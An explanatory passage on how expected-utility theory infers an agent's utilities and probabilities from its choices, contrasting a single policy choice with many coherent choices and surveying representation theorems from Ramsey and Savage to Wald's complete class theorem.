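# Eliciting a utility function from one policy choice or from many coherent choices

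## Choices, policies and utility functions

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. It describes an agent (usually a person, but in principle anything that deliberates and acts) with a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. On this account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

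Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so since the 1920s decision theorists have inferred them from choices. They suppose that an agent has chosen, or would choose, among a great many options, and prove that if the choices are consistent with one another in certain ways, some utility function reproduces all of them. The best known of these results, Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, also yields the agent's probabilities.

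Some agents make only one choice. Updateless agents, which theorists have discussed since 2009, select a complete plan before they observe anything and then follow it. Theorists dispute how much such a choice can reveal about a utility function, and whether an agent that makes only one choice has any reason to have a utility function.

### States, events, acts and lotteries

Choosing whether to take an umbrella on a walk can illustrate the basic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a version with three outcomes: a very comfortable stroll (dry, with nothing to carry), a comfortable stroll (with the umbrella, whatever the weather) and a miserable wet stroll. We add a morning forecast, which is either "sunny" or "rainy" and is sometimes wrong.

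A state is one complete way the world might be. Here a state specifies both the forecast and the weather, so there are four states. An event is a set of states. For example, "it rains" is the event that contains the two states with rain, one for each forecast.

An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home is the act that leads to a miserable stroll in the two rainy states and a very comfortable one in the two dry states. The definition also allows acts that no one could perform, such as the encyclopedia's example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll even when no rain falls. With three outcomes and four states there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 acts, most of them just as strange. Savage's theorem concerns an agent that ranks every such function, over a far richer set of states than these four.

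A lottery is a list of outcomes with given probabilities. For an act, the agent has to supply the probabilities herself. If the walker knows that the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home amounts to a lottery with a 60% chance of a very comfortable stroll and a 40% chance of a miserable one.

Lotteries also give utility numbers their meaning. Suppose the walker prefers more comfortable strolls. We can assign utility 0 to the miserable stroll and 1 to the very comfortable one. To find the utility of the comfortable stroll, we offer her a choice between that stroll for certain and a lottery between the two extremes, and vary the chances until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of the very comfortable stroll, the comfortable stroll has utility 3/4. The values 0 and 1 are a convention. If we used 1 and 5 instead, the comfortable stroll would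 have utility 4, and every comparison of average utilities would come out the same way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. When decision theorists call a utility function unique, they mean unique apart from the zero and the unit.

### Menus, policies and expected utility

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Once the walker has heard the forecast, her menu has two options, to take the umbrella or to leave it. She could instead decide the night before what she will do in response to each forecast. She would then be choosing a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every observation she might make. With two forecasts and two actions, there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies. The number grows quickly with the size of the problem. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: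 Foundations of Computational Agents* has an umbrella problem with three forecasts and eight policies, and a slightly larger fire alarm problem with two decisions and 1,024 policies (section *Sequential Decisions*).

Each policy leads to a definite outcome in each state, so each policy is also an act. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of s times the utility of the outcome that f has in s:

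EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

The table shows this formula applied to the four policies, using utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 for the three outcomes and made-up probabilities for the states.

| Policy | Sunny forecast, dry (0.5) | Sunny forecast, rain (0.1) | Rainy forecast, dry (0.1) | Rainy forecast, rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | comfortable | comfortable | comfortable | comfortable | 0.75 |
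| Never take it | very comfortable | miserable | very comfortable | miserable | 0.60 |
| Take it if "rainy" | very comfortable | miserable | comfortable | comfortable | 0.80 |
| Take it if "sunny" | comfortable | comfortable | very comfortable | miserable | 0.55 |

Following the forecast scores highest. This result depends on the distances between the utilities of the three strolls as well as on the order in which the walker ranks them. If the comfortable stroll had utility 0.9, it would still rank between the other two, but always taking the umbrella would score 0.90 and following the forecast only 0.86. This is why the theory needs utilities with meaningful distances between them, and why decision theorists ask about lotteries.

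If the walker ranks the four policies in the order of the last column, then the utilities and probabilities used for the table are an expected-utility representation of her preferences, meaning that ordering the policies by expected utility gives her own ranking. This does not imply that she calculates anything.

### What one choice leaves out

A preference ordering covers every pair of options. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n options, so there are six for the four policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the simplest way of inferring preference from choice, in which an option counts as at least as good as another if the agent chose it from a menu that contained both. One choice from a menu of n options therefore yields at most n − 1 comparisons, each between the chosen option and one of the others.

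So if the walker chooses to follow the forecast, an observer learns that she ranks this policy at least as high as each of the other three. The observer doesn't learn how she ranks those three against each other, which leaves three of the six pairs open. She might, for example, rank never taking the umbrella second or last. In the fire alarm problem, one choice settles a much smaller share of the pairs, 1,023 out of 523,776.

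Even the comparisons the observer does get are weak, showing only that one option is at least as good as another, not that it is better. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent who is indifferent between two options might pick one at random, and her choice would look the same as one based on a real preference.

The walker may have no ranking of the remaining policies to discover. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who must choose one of five objects and knows she prefers A to the rest. She does not need to rank the other four.

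An observer can infer more from one choice by assuming more about the agent. Suppose he assumes that the walker maximises expected utility. Each forecast then contributes a separate term to a policy's expected utility, and the policy she chose must do at least as well as any alternative on each term. The policy that does the opposite on both forecasts, taking the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny, therefore can't rank above any of the others. The observer now knows the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, and only the order of the two middle policies is open. But because he assumed that her preferences have the expected-utility form, this inference can't help him establish that they do.

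The usual way to fill in the missing comparisons is to consider what the agent would choose from other menus. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sees "little hope" of determining anyone's utilities from actual choices alone, because the standard methods require many choices that most people never face. These methods therefore rely on dispositions, meaning what the agent would do if someone offered her the choice. But being offered a strange choice gives the agent new information, which changes her beliefs. If the walker learned that someone had banned all but two policies, her choice between them might not match how she ranks them now.

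### Two senses of "a single policy"

The phrase "a single policy" can describe two different situations. In one, the walker selects one of the four policies on Sunday evening. Each policy is a complete plan, so she makes one choice and decides nothing further.

In the other, a neighbour watches her leave the house every morning for a year and works out that she carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is rainy. He too has found a single policy, but from some 365 actions, each chosen from two options after a forecast that he also heard. Unlike the Sunday selection, his evidence could have been inconsistent or incomplete. She might have taken the umbrella after one rainy forecast and left it after the next, in which case no fixed rule of this kind would have described her. If one of the forecasts never came up that year, he would not know how she responds to it.

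From across the street, the neighbour can't tell whether she decides afresh each morning or is carrying out what she decided on Sunday. To distinguish these cases, we can say that an agent *selects* a policy when it chooses a whole plan at once, and that someone *observes* a policy when they watch a rule operate at many decision points.

### Four questions about a set of choices

Recovering an agent's utility function from her choices is called elicitation. It involves several claims that are easy to confuse, so it is worth asking four questions separately of any set of choices, whether it contains one or thousands:

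1. Does some utility function fit the choices?
2. Is it unique?
3. Could the choices have failed to fit any utility function?
4. Does the agent have a reason to have preferences of that form?

Many choices can contradict one another. If they don't, each can rule out some of the utility functions that fit the others. A single choice cannot contradict another and leaves most comparisons open. Even if a utility function fits that choice, other utility functions may fit it too, the fit may not be a real test, and the agent may have no reason to have a utility function.

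Fit is the easiest to obtain. A utility function rationalises a set of choices if it ranks every chosen option as optimal. A function that gives all outcomes the same number therefore rationalises any choices, because all options tie for best. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) make the same point in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, so their definition requires the chosen option to be the only best one on the menu.

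Decision theorists use the term "identification" for narrowing the candidate utility functions to a unique one, apart from its zero and unit. The walker's choice of policy falls well short of that. With the probabilities in the table, and utilities of 1 for the very comfortable stroll and 0 for the miserable one, following the forecast is optimal for any utility of the comfortable stroll from 1/4 to 5/6. She might find the umbrella a slight nuisance or nearly as bad as a soaking.

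Several choices are coherent if a single ranking of the options could produce them all. Osborne and Rubinstein count the possibilities for three options. An agent who picks one option from the full menu and one from each of the three possible pairs can do so in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways, and only six of these fit a ranking. An agent whose choices are coherent has therefore passed a test that most patterns fail. If we see only her choice from the full menu, she cannot fail the test, because each of the three possible choices fits a ranking.

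In the umbrella example too, each of the four policies is the single best one for some walker. Always taking the umbrella is best for someone who rates the comfortable stroll at 0.9, and never taking it is best for someone who rates that stroll at 0.2. Even the perverse policy of taking it only on a sunny forecast is best for a walker who loves getting wet and rates the miserable stroll at 1, the comfortable one at 0.5 and the very comfortable one at 0.

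A single choice can sometimes rule out every utility function over a given set of outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells an example from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She can give the treat to Abbie, give it to Ben, or toss a fair coin, and she strictly prefers the coin. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of the coin toss is halfway between those of the other two options, so it can't be higher than both. No utility function over those two outcomes fits her choice if we know it wasn't a tie. A defender of the theory can reply that these outcomes leave out the fairness of the draw, which the mother cares about. So whether some utility function fits a single choice depends on how finely we describe outcomes and whether we count ties as a fit.

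Whether an agent has reason to make choices that fit a utility function is a separate question, because her choices might fit one by accident. The best-known argument that they *ought* to fit one is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C. She pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she ends up with what she started with, minus three pence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes a flaw in this version, which is that an agent who foresees the whole sequence will stop after the first swap. But it also describes a modified sequence in which even a far-sighted agent with these preferences pays a penny she could have kept. The loss comes from how her preferences combine over several possible trades, since no single swap is a mistake given her preferences.

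The reasons for having a complete ranking are weaker still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the missing comparisons could be filled in without breaking any other requirement. A walker who has picked her policy and never thought about the other three meets that standard.

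## 1926 to 1963: utilities derived from many choices

Most later work on inferring utilities from choices goes back to four texts: Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with a proof added in 1947), Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and a 1963 paper by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Each states or sketches a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, they can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

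Some of the axioms require the agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. Others, which we can call richness assumptions, guarantee that she has enough options to rank. They get less attention in textbooks, but they are the axioms that an agent with a single choice most obviously fails to satisfy.

### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. He doubted that they could find this out by introspection, since our firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling. He therefore turned to choices, but a choice depends on both beliefs and desires. If a walker leaves her umbrella at home, she may be confident that the day will stay dry, or she may not much mind getting wet.

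Suppose the very comfortable stroll has a utility of 1, the miserable one 0, and the comfortable stroll with the umbrella u. If r is her probability of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 − r, and taking it has u. If she leaves it, we learn only that 1 − r is at least u. That is true if r = 0.1 and u = 0.8, but also if r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, so watching her make the same choice again would not narrow down the values.

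Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs Ramsey's solution. It starts with an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. (Ramsey's term for a proposition of this kind is "ethically neutral".) Suppose she prefers X to Y, but is indifferent between getting X on heads and Y on tails and getting Y on heads and X on tails. If h is her probability of heads, then

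h · u(X) + (1 − h) · u(Y) = h · u(Y) + (1 − h) · u(X)

Since u(X) and u(Y) differ, this can only hold if h = 1/2, which gives us one of her probabilities without our knowing any of her utilities.

We can then use the coin to build a scale for utility. We look for an outcome that the walker values exactly as much as a coin toss between the very comfortable stroll and the miserable one, and assign it 1/2. An outcome that the walker values exactly as much as a coin toss between that one and the very comfortable stroll gets 3/4, and so on. Marking the scale in eighths takes seven of these indifferences, and sixteenths take fifteen.

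With utilities in hand, we can work out her probability for any other event. Suppose she values leaving the umbrella at home exactly as much as some outcome with utility 0.6. Leaving it gives her 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so her probability of a dry day must be 0.6. In general, if outcome Z is exactly as good for her as "X if E happens, Y if it doesn't", then

P(E) = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y))

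This procedure needs a great many outcomes. Ramsey's axioms guarantee that for any two prospects there is another halfway between them in value, which can't hold for an agent who considers only three kinds of stroll. His neutral events are also harder to find than they seem. Bradley points out that no event is neutral with respect to everything, because anyone who will win a prize if a coin lands heads cares whether it does. Bradley's version requires only that the event not affect how the agent values other propositions. Elliott's later paper, *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, proves a theorem that doesn't need neutral events.

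Bradley also stresses that Ramsey was measuring beliefs on the assumption that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Ramsey offered little argument that they should, and he did not finish the proof, which he thought would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

### The standard gamble

Von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, avoided the problem of separating beliefs from desires by stating the probabilities in advance. Their agent ranks lotteries, and her ranking has to satisfy four axioms:

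1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, she considers at least one to be at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any third lottery C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportion.

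The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. The agent treats each of these compound lotteries as equal to a simple lottery with the same overall chances. The agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function represents it. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

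The main tool of the proof is the standard gamble, a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. We used one earlier to find that the comfortable stroll had utility 3/4 for our walker. A second walker dislikes carrying an umbrella a little more. She is indifferent between the comfortable stroll and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the very comfortable one, so the comfortable stroll has utility 0.7 for her. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a standard gamble the walker finds equally good.

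Now she faces a lottery with a 20% chance of the very comfortable stroll, a 50% chance of the comfortable one and a 30% chance of the miserable one. By independence, we can replace the comfortable stroll with the gamble she finds equally good, and the new lottery will be as good as the old one. The new lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, and its total chance of the best is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. We can reduce every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome in this way. The axioms also imply that she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so she ranks all lotteries by this number, which is the lottery's expected utility.

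We learn far more about a utility from an indifference than from a single choice. Suppose we had only seen the second walker choose the comfortable stroll over a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the very comfortable one. If she maximises expected utility, the comfortable stroll's utility could be anything from 0.6 to 1. If she then turns the stroll down for a gamble with a 0.8 chance, the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8. When each gamble's probability is set at the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, so ten choices can narrow a range of 0 to 1 to less than a thousandth. "She is indifferent at 0.7" is a theorist's shorthand for a long series of choices, or for the agent's own report of where her preference changes.

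Independence connects her ranking of one pair of lotteries to her ranking of another, so testing it usually requires at least two choices, as in the pairs the economist Maurice Allais made famous in the 1950s.

### Savage's axioms

Real decisions rarely come with probabilities attached. Savage, a statistician, set out to derive them from preferences, along with utilities. His agent ranks acts, and the axioms below, which follow the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apply to her ranking:

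- P1: The ranking is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it makes no difference to their ranking what that shared outcome is.
- P3: She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, leaving aside events she regards as impossible.
- P4: If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would still do so with a different prize.
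- P5: She isn't indifferent between all acts.
- P6: If she prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not alter her preference, however good or bad the new outcome.

(A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.)

Suppose acts f and g both lead to a very comfortable stroll if the day is dry. If it rains, f leads to a comfortable stroll and g to a miserable one, and the walker prefers f. By the sure-thing principle, she should still prefer f if we change both acts so that a dry day brings a miserable stroll, because the acts still differ only when it rains. The principle plays the same role here as independence does for lotteries.

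Savage infers the agent's probabilities from her choices between bets. If she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, with the same prize for either, she considers rain more probable. P4 ensures that this ranking doesn't depend on the prize. The first five axioms ensure that these comparisons are complete and transitive, and that adding the same extra states to two events never changes which is more probable.

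Even comparisons this orderly need not come from any set of numerical probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a counterexample with five states in 1959.

### Five horses

This version uses made-up weights. Five horses run a race that exactly one of them will win. A bettor can stake one fixed prize on any set of horses, from none to all five, which gives 32 possible bets. She gives the horses weights of 13 for A, 2 for B, 10 for C, 6 for D and 22 for E. She ranks the bets by total weight, except that she puts the bet on A, B and C, which totals 25, above the bet on D and E, which totals 28. No other bet has a total between these two.

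Her ranking is still complete and transitive, since she has only swapped two neighbours. The swap also can't conflict with how she ranks larger or smaller sets, because the two bets share no horse and between them cover the whole field, so we cannot add a horse to both or take one away from both. Her ranking therefore satisfies P1 to P5 across all 496 pairs of bets. But it includes these four preferences:

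| She would rather bet on | than on |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| C, D | A, B |
| B, E | A, C |
| A, B, C | D, E |

If she had probabilities for the five horses, each set on the left would be more probable than the set beside it, so the left column would have a greater total probability than the right. But the totals must be equal because each column contains A, B and C twice and D and E once, so no probabilities fit.

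The bettor's choices are coherent in our earlier sense, because a single ranking produces her choices from every possible menu of bets, but they have no expected-utility representation. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that this cannot happen with four or fewer states.

P6 closes the gap by requiring more events. Suppose each state also specifies the results of ten coin tosses, and the agent considers all 1,024 possible sequences equally probable. We can then compare any other event with sets of sequences. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on 409 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 410 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, or about 0.4. More tosses narrow the range as far as we like. If the bettor must rank her 32 bets together with bets on coin tosses, and the full ranking must satisfy P1 to P6, she can no longer hold all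 four preferences in the table.

Finding an agent's probabilities requires many events but few outcomes. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this stage of Savage's argument needs only two outcomes that the agent doesn't value equally. But bets with one fixed prize don't show how much she wants anything else, so we have to vary the outcomes to find her utilities. Savage does this once he has the probabilities. Each act then amounts to a lottery, so he can apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

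This two-stage method also solves the puzzle of the walker who left her umbrella at home. Her bets on rain and on the coin show that r is, say, 0.4. Her choices between the comfortable stroll and gambles on the coin then determine u.

### A roulette wheel at the racetrack

P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states, which makes Savage's proof long and difficult. Anscombe and Aumann shortened it by combining his approach with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Their agent faces a horse race with no given probabilities and a roulette wheel whose chances she knows. An act in their theory assigns each horse a lottery rather than a prize. The HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes this as a lottery ticket that she gets to play if that horse wins.

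The wheel supplies all the finely divided events, so the race can have as few as two horses. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, describe how to find the agent's probability that a horse will win. We offer her a choice between a bet on the horse and a spin of the wheel, with the same good and bad prizes, and adjust the wheel until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the wheel gives a 30% chance of the good prize, her probability that the horse will win is 0.3.

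Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a utility function for the lotteries she might play within a single state, but the axioms so far don't guarantee that this function is the same in every state. Anscombe and Aumann must therefore add the axiom that she ranks lotteries the same way whichever horse wins.

Sarin and Wakker attribute the popularity of this approach to its transparent axioms and simple proofs. But it requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of lotteries to horses, and there are infinitely many of these even with two horses and two prizes.

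### Acts that nobody could offer

Savage's theory has a similar cost. His agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, including constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu show how odd this becomes by using one of Savage's own examples. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. With two states and three acts, the problem has six outcomes:

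| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

There are 36 functions from the two states to the six outcomes. The man can perform three of them, none of which is constant. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one, which Gaifman and Liu call miraculous.

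Savage had a reason not to describe the outcomes more simply. In another of his examples, a woman going on a picnic must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before she knows whether her friends will be near water or near a court. If the outcomes were just "has a bathing suit" and "has a racquet", her preference between them would depend on where the picnic was, which would violate P3. So Savage described the outcomes as experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. The corresponding constant act then has to provide a refreshing swim even at a picnic with no water.

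The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a tension within the theory. P3 and the sure-thing principle are only plausible if the outcomes include everything the agent cares about, but the more detail we put into an outcome, the fewer states it could occur in. We could replace the outcomes with sums of money, which can be paid in any state, but Gaifman and Liu reply that this gives up the theory's main attraction, its ability to evaluate things other than money. Theorists were still debating in 2026 whether an agent's ranking of impossible acts could be evidence of anything.

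Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids impossible acts. His agent ranks propositions she considers possible, such as "I take the umbrella and it rains", and values each one as an average over the ways it could come true. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. His theorem still assumes that propositions can be divided without limit. According to the encyclopedia, an agent can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more probable. Without the impossible acts, Jeffrey's theory lacks much of what Savage used to identify an agent's beliefs.

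### Probability times utility

Even Savage's full set of acts leaves something open. His theorem yields unique probabilities only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out what happens without that assumption. Each state s contributes P(s) · u(f(s)) to the expected utility of an act f. If we replace P(s) with another positive probability Q(s), and multiply the utilities in that state by P(s)/Q(s), the contribution stays the same:

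Q(s) · [P(s)/Q(s)] · u(f(s)) = P(s) · u(f(s))

Take our original walker, who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and values the three strolls at 1, 0.75 and 0. Compare her with someone who considers rain and dry weather equally likely, but whose utilities are 1.2 times as large on dry days and 0.8 times as large on wet ones:

| Outcome | Walker's utility | Other agent's, if dry | Other agent's, if rain |
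|---|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable stroll | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Comfortable stroll | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Miserable stroll | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the walker and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for the other agent. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.75 for both. Their expected utilities are also equal for every other act, including the impossible ones, so they would make the same choice from every menu. No choice between acts could therefore show which of them thinks rain is less likely.

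P3 and P4 don't rule this out, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number preserves their order. Baccelli concludes that we could describe every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities. We couldn't even tell which events an agent considers impossible, since someone who is certain it won't rain behaves like someone who thinks it might but doesn't care what happens to her if it does.

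This problem affects utilities less than it affects probabilities. In every state that the agent considers possible, the order of the outcomes and the order of the differences between them stay the same. In the table, the gap between the miserable and comfortable strolls is three times the gap between the comfortable and very comfortable ones, whichever column we use. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify the agent's desires but leave her beliefs essentially unidentified.

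The probability we infer from a trader's choices can depend on which currency we assume has constant utility. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if some event E happens and 200 yen if it doesn't. A trader values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between receiving a dollar if E happens and receiving a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar has the same utility to her either way, her probability of E is 1/2. But she is also, in effect, indifferent between 100 yen if E happens and 200 yen if it doesn't, so if a yen has the same utility either way, her probability of E is 2/3.

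Savage found a case where two seemingly equivalent sets of preferences led to different probabilities and utilities, and he attributed the difference to describing the world too coarsely. *State-Dependent Utilities* traces it to two representations that treat different acts as constant, as in the currency example. Aumann later wrote to Savage about the problem of state-dependent utility, and the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* was published in 1987. Baccelli lists their exchange among the early statements of the problem, after work by the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961.

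More choices of the same kind can't identify a unique utility function, because the agent has already ranked every act. One remedy is to have her also rank hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. The walker would have to compare gambles that determine both whether it rains and what kind of stroll she has. *State-Dependent Utilities* proves that adding these rankings lets us find a unique utility function, even one that varies with the state. More often, theorists assume that utility doesn't depend on the state and take the resulting probabilities as the agent's own.

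### How few acts are enough

Later authors have shown that the theorems hold with far fewer acts. Gaifman and Liu keep P1 to P6 but need only two constant acts, provided that each act has finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose one constant act gives a good outcome and the other a bad one. Any act that ranks between them is exactly as good as a bet that gives the good outcome if some event happens and the bad one otherwise. The probability of that event can serve as the act's utility. The man with the eggs therefore never has to consider a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. He still has to rank a great many bets, because P6 requires events that can be divided without limit.

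Sarin and Wakker shorten the list further by keeping the roulette wheel. In their example, a bettor at a three-horse race has three real options. She can bet $1 on horse 1 for a net gain of $9 if it wins, bet $1 on horse 2 for a net gain of $1 if it wins, or not bet. A losing bet costs her the dollar, so the possible prizes are $9, $1, $0 and −$1. Anscombe and Aumann's theory requires her to rank all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways of assigning these prizes to the horses (Sarin and Wakker miscount them as 81), along with every way of assigning lotteries over the prizes to the horses.

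Sarin and Wakker need only the lotteries, the real options, and bets that pay $1 if a given set of horses includes the winner and −$1 if it doesn't. There are six of these bets, excluding those on the empty set and the full field. One of the six is the real bet on horse 2, so the bettor has to imagine only five acts that nobody has offered her.

If we assume that she maximises expected utility and that her utilities don't depend on which horse wins, we need even fewer comparisons. We set the utility of $9 at 1 and that of −$1 at 0. Two standard gambles might then show that $1 has utility 0.3 and $0 has utility 0.15, and two comparisons with the wheel might show that she gives horse 1 a probability of 0.1 and horse 2 a probability of 0.6. Her expected utility is 0.1 for betting on horse 1, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for betting on horse 2 and 0.15 for not betting, so she bets on horse 2. These four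 indifferences fix all the numbers. We can use the remaining comparisons to test whether she has such numbers at all. For example, she should be indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if either horse 1 or horse 2 wins and a 0.7 chance of $1 on the wheel.

If we had seen only her choice of the bet on horse 2, we would have two inequalities for the same four unknowns. The probability of horse 2 times the utility of $1 is at least the probability of horse 1, and at least the utility of $0.

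## From the 1940s: what the choice of one policy reveals

The bettor's choice of horse 2 gave us two inequalities in four unknowns. We learn more from a single choice if we already know the agent's utilities and lack only her probabilities. Statisticians are often in roughly this position. They can say how bad each mistake would be but not how likely each hypothesis is, and before they see any data they choose a rule for responding to it, which we would call a policy. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved a theorem about which of these rules are worth considering. We can use it to work out which policies an expected-utility maximiser could have chosen.

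### Dominance

Wald evaluates each policy separately in each state. Suppose the walker still values the three strolls at 1, 0.75 and 0, but a state now specifies only the weather. In the earlier table, the forecast was "sunny" on five-sixths of dry days and a quarter of rainy ones. If she follows the forecast, her average utility is 0.96 on dry days (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.75) and 0.56 on rainy ones (3/4 × 0.75). If she takes the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny, she averages 0.79 and 0.19. Following the forecast is better whether or not it rains, so we can reject the other policy without knowing how likely rain is.

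One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If it does better in every state, it strictly dominates. Statisticians call a policy admissible if no other policy dominates it. These other policies include mixtures, in which the agent picks a policy at random with fixed chances.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the class of all policies that maximise expected utility for some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states before any observation. He showed that, "under some weak conditions", for any policy outside this class, some policy inside it does at least as well in every state. A statistician can therefore ignore every policy outside the class without losing anything, which is why results of this kind are called complete class theorems.

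The result is simplest when there are finitely many states. Every admissible policy is then optimal for some prior, and every policy that is optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability is admissible (summarised in Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*).

### Three options and a fourth

Suppose an agent chooses one of three policies, and we know the utility of each in two states:

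| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Let p be her probability of state 1. The expected utilities are 10p for A, 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p for B, and 10(1 − p) for C. B is at least as good as A if p is at most 2/3, and at least as good as C if p is at least 4/11, so if she chooses B, her probability could be anything from 4/11 to 2/3. Choosing A would fit any p from 2/3 up, and choosing C any p up to 4/11, so every choice from this menu fits some prior.

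One choice can determine the prior in special cases. If she chose to toss a coin between A and B, her prior would have to be p = 2/3, since any other value would make one of them better than the toss. But an agent who is indifferent between A and B gains nothing by tossing a coin, so an observer would rarely see this choice.

Now suppose the menu is A, C and an option D that is worth 4 in both states. (We leave out B because it is worth more than D in both states.) Neither A nor C dominates D, since D is better than A in state 2 and better than C in state 1. But an even mixture of A and C is worth 5 in each state, so the expected utilities of A and C average 5 for every p. At least one of them is therefore worth 5 or more, and no prior makes D the best choice. If the agent chooses D, she isn't maximising expected utility with these utilities.

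The argument works even if the mixture isn't on the menu, because we use the mixture only to prove that A or C always beats D. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, used the general result to study what follows if the players in a game are rational. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent if and only if no mixture of strategies strictly dominates it. If we replace the opponent's strategies with states of the world, we get a test for a single choice.

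If D were worth 5 in both states, it would fit p = 1/2, but only tied with the other two options. According to a version of the lemma in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023), an action is the *only* best one for some belief if and only if no mixture of the other actions does at least as well in every state. An observer who knows that the agent wasn't indifferent could therefore reject this D as well.

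### The supporting line

We can prove Wald's theorem for this example with a graph. We plot each option as a point, with its utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and their mixtures fill it in.

The points that would dominate B lie above it, to its right, or both, and form a quadrant with its corner at B. Since nothing dominates B, the triangle contains none of these points. The triangle and the quadrant are each convex, meaning that a straight line connecting any two points in the shape stays inside it. A straight line can always separate two convex sets whose interiors don't overlap, and here that line passes through B.

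The quadrant goes on forever upwards and to the right, so the line can't slope upwards without cutting into it. We can therefore write the line as

p · x + (1 − p) · y = c

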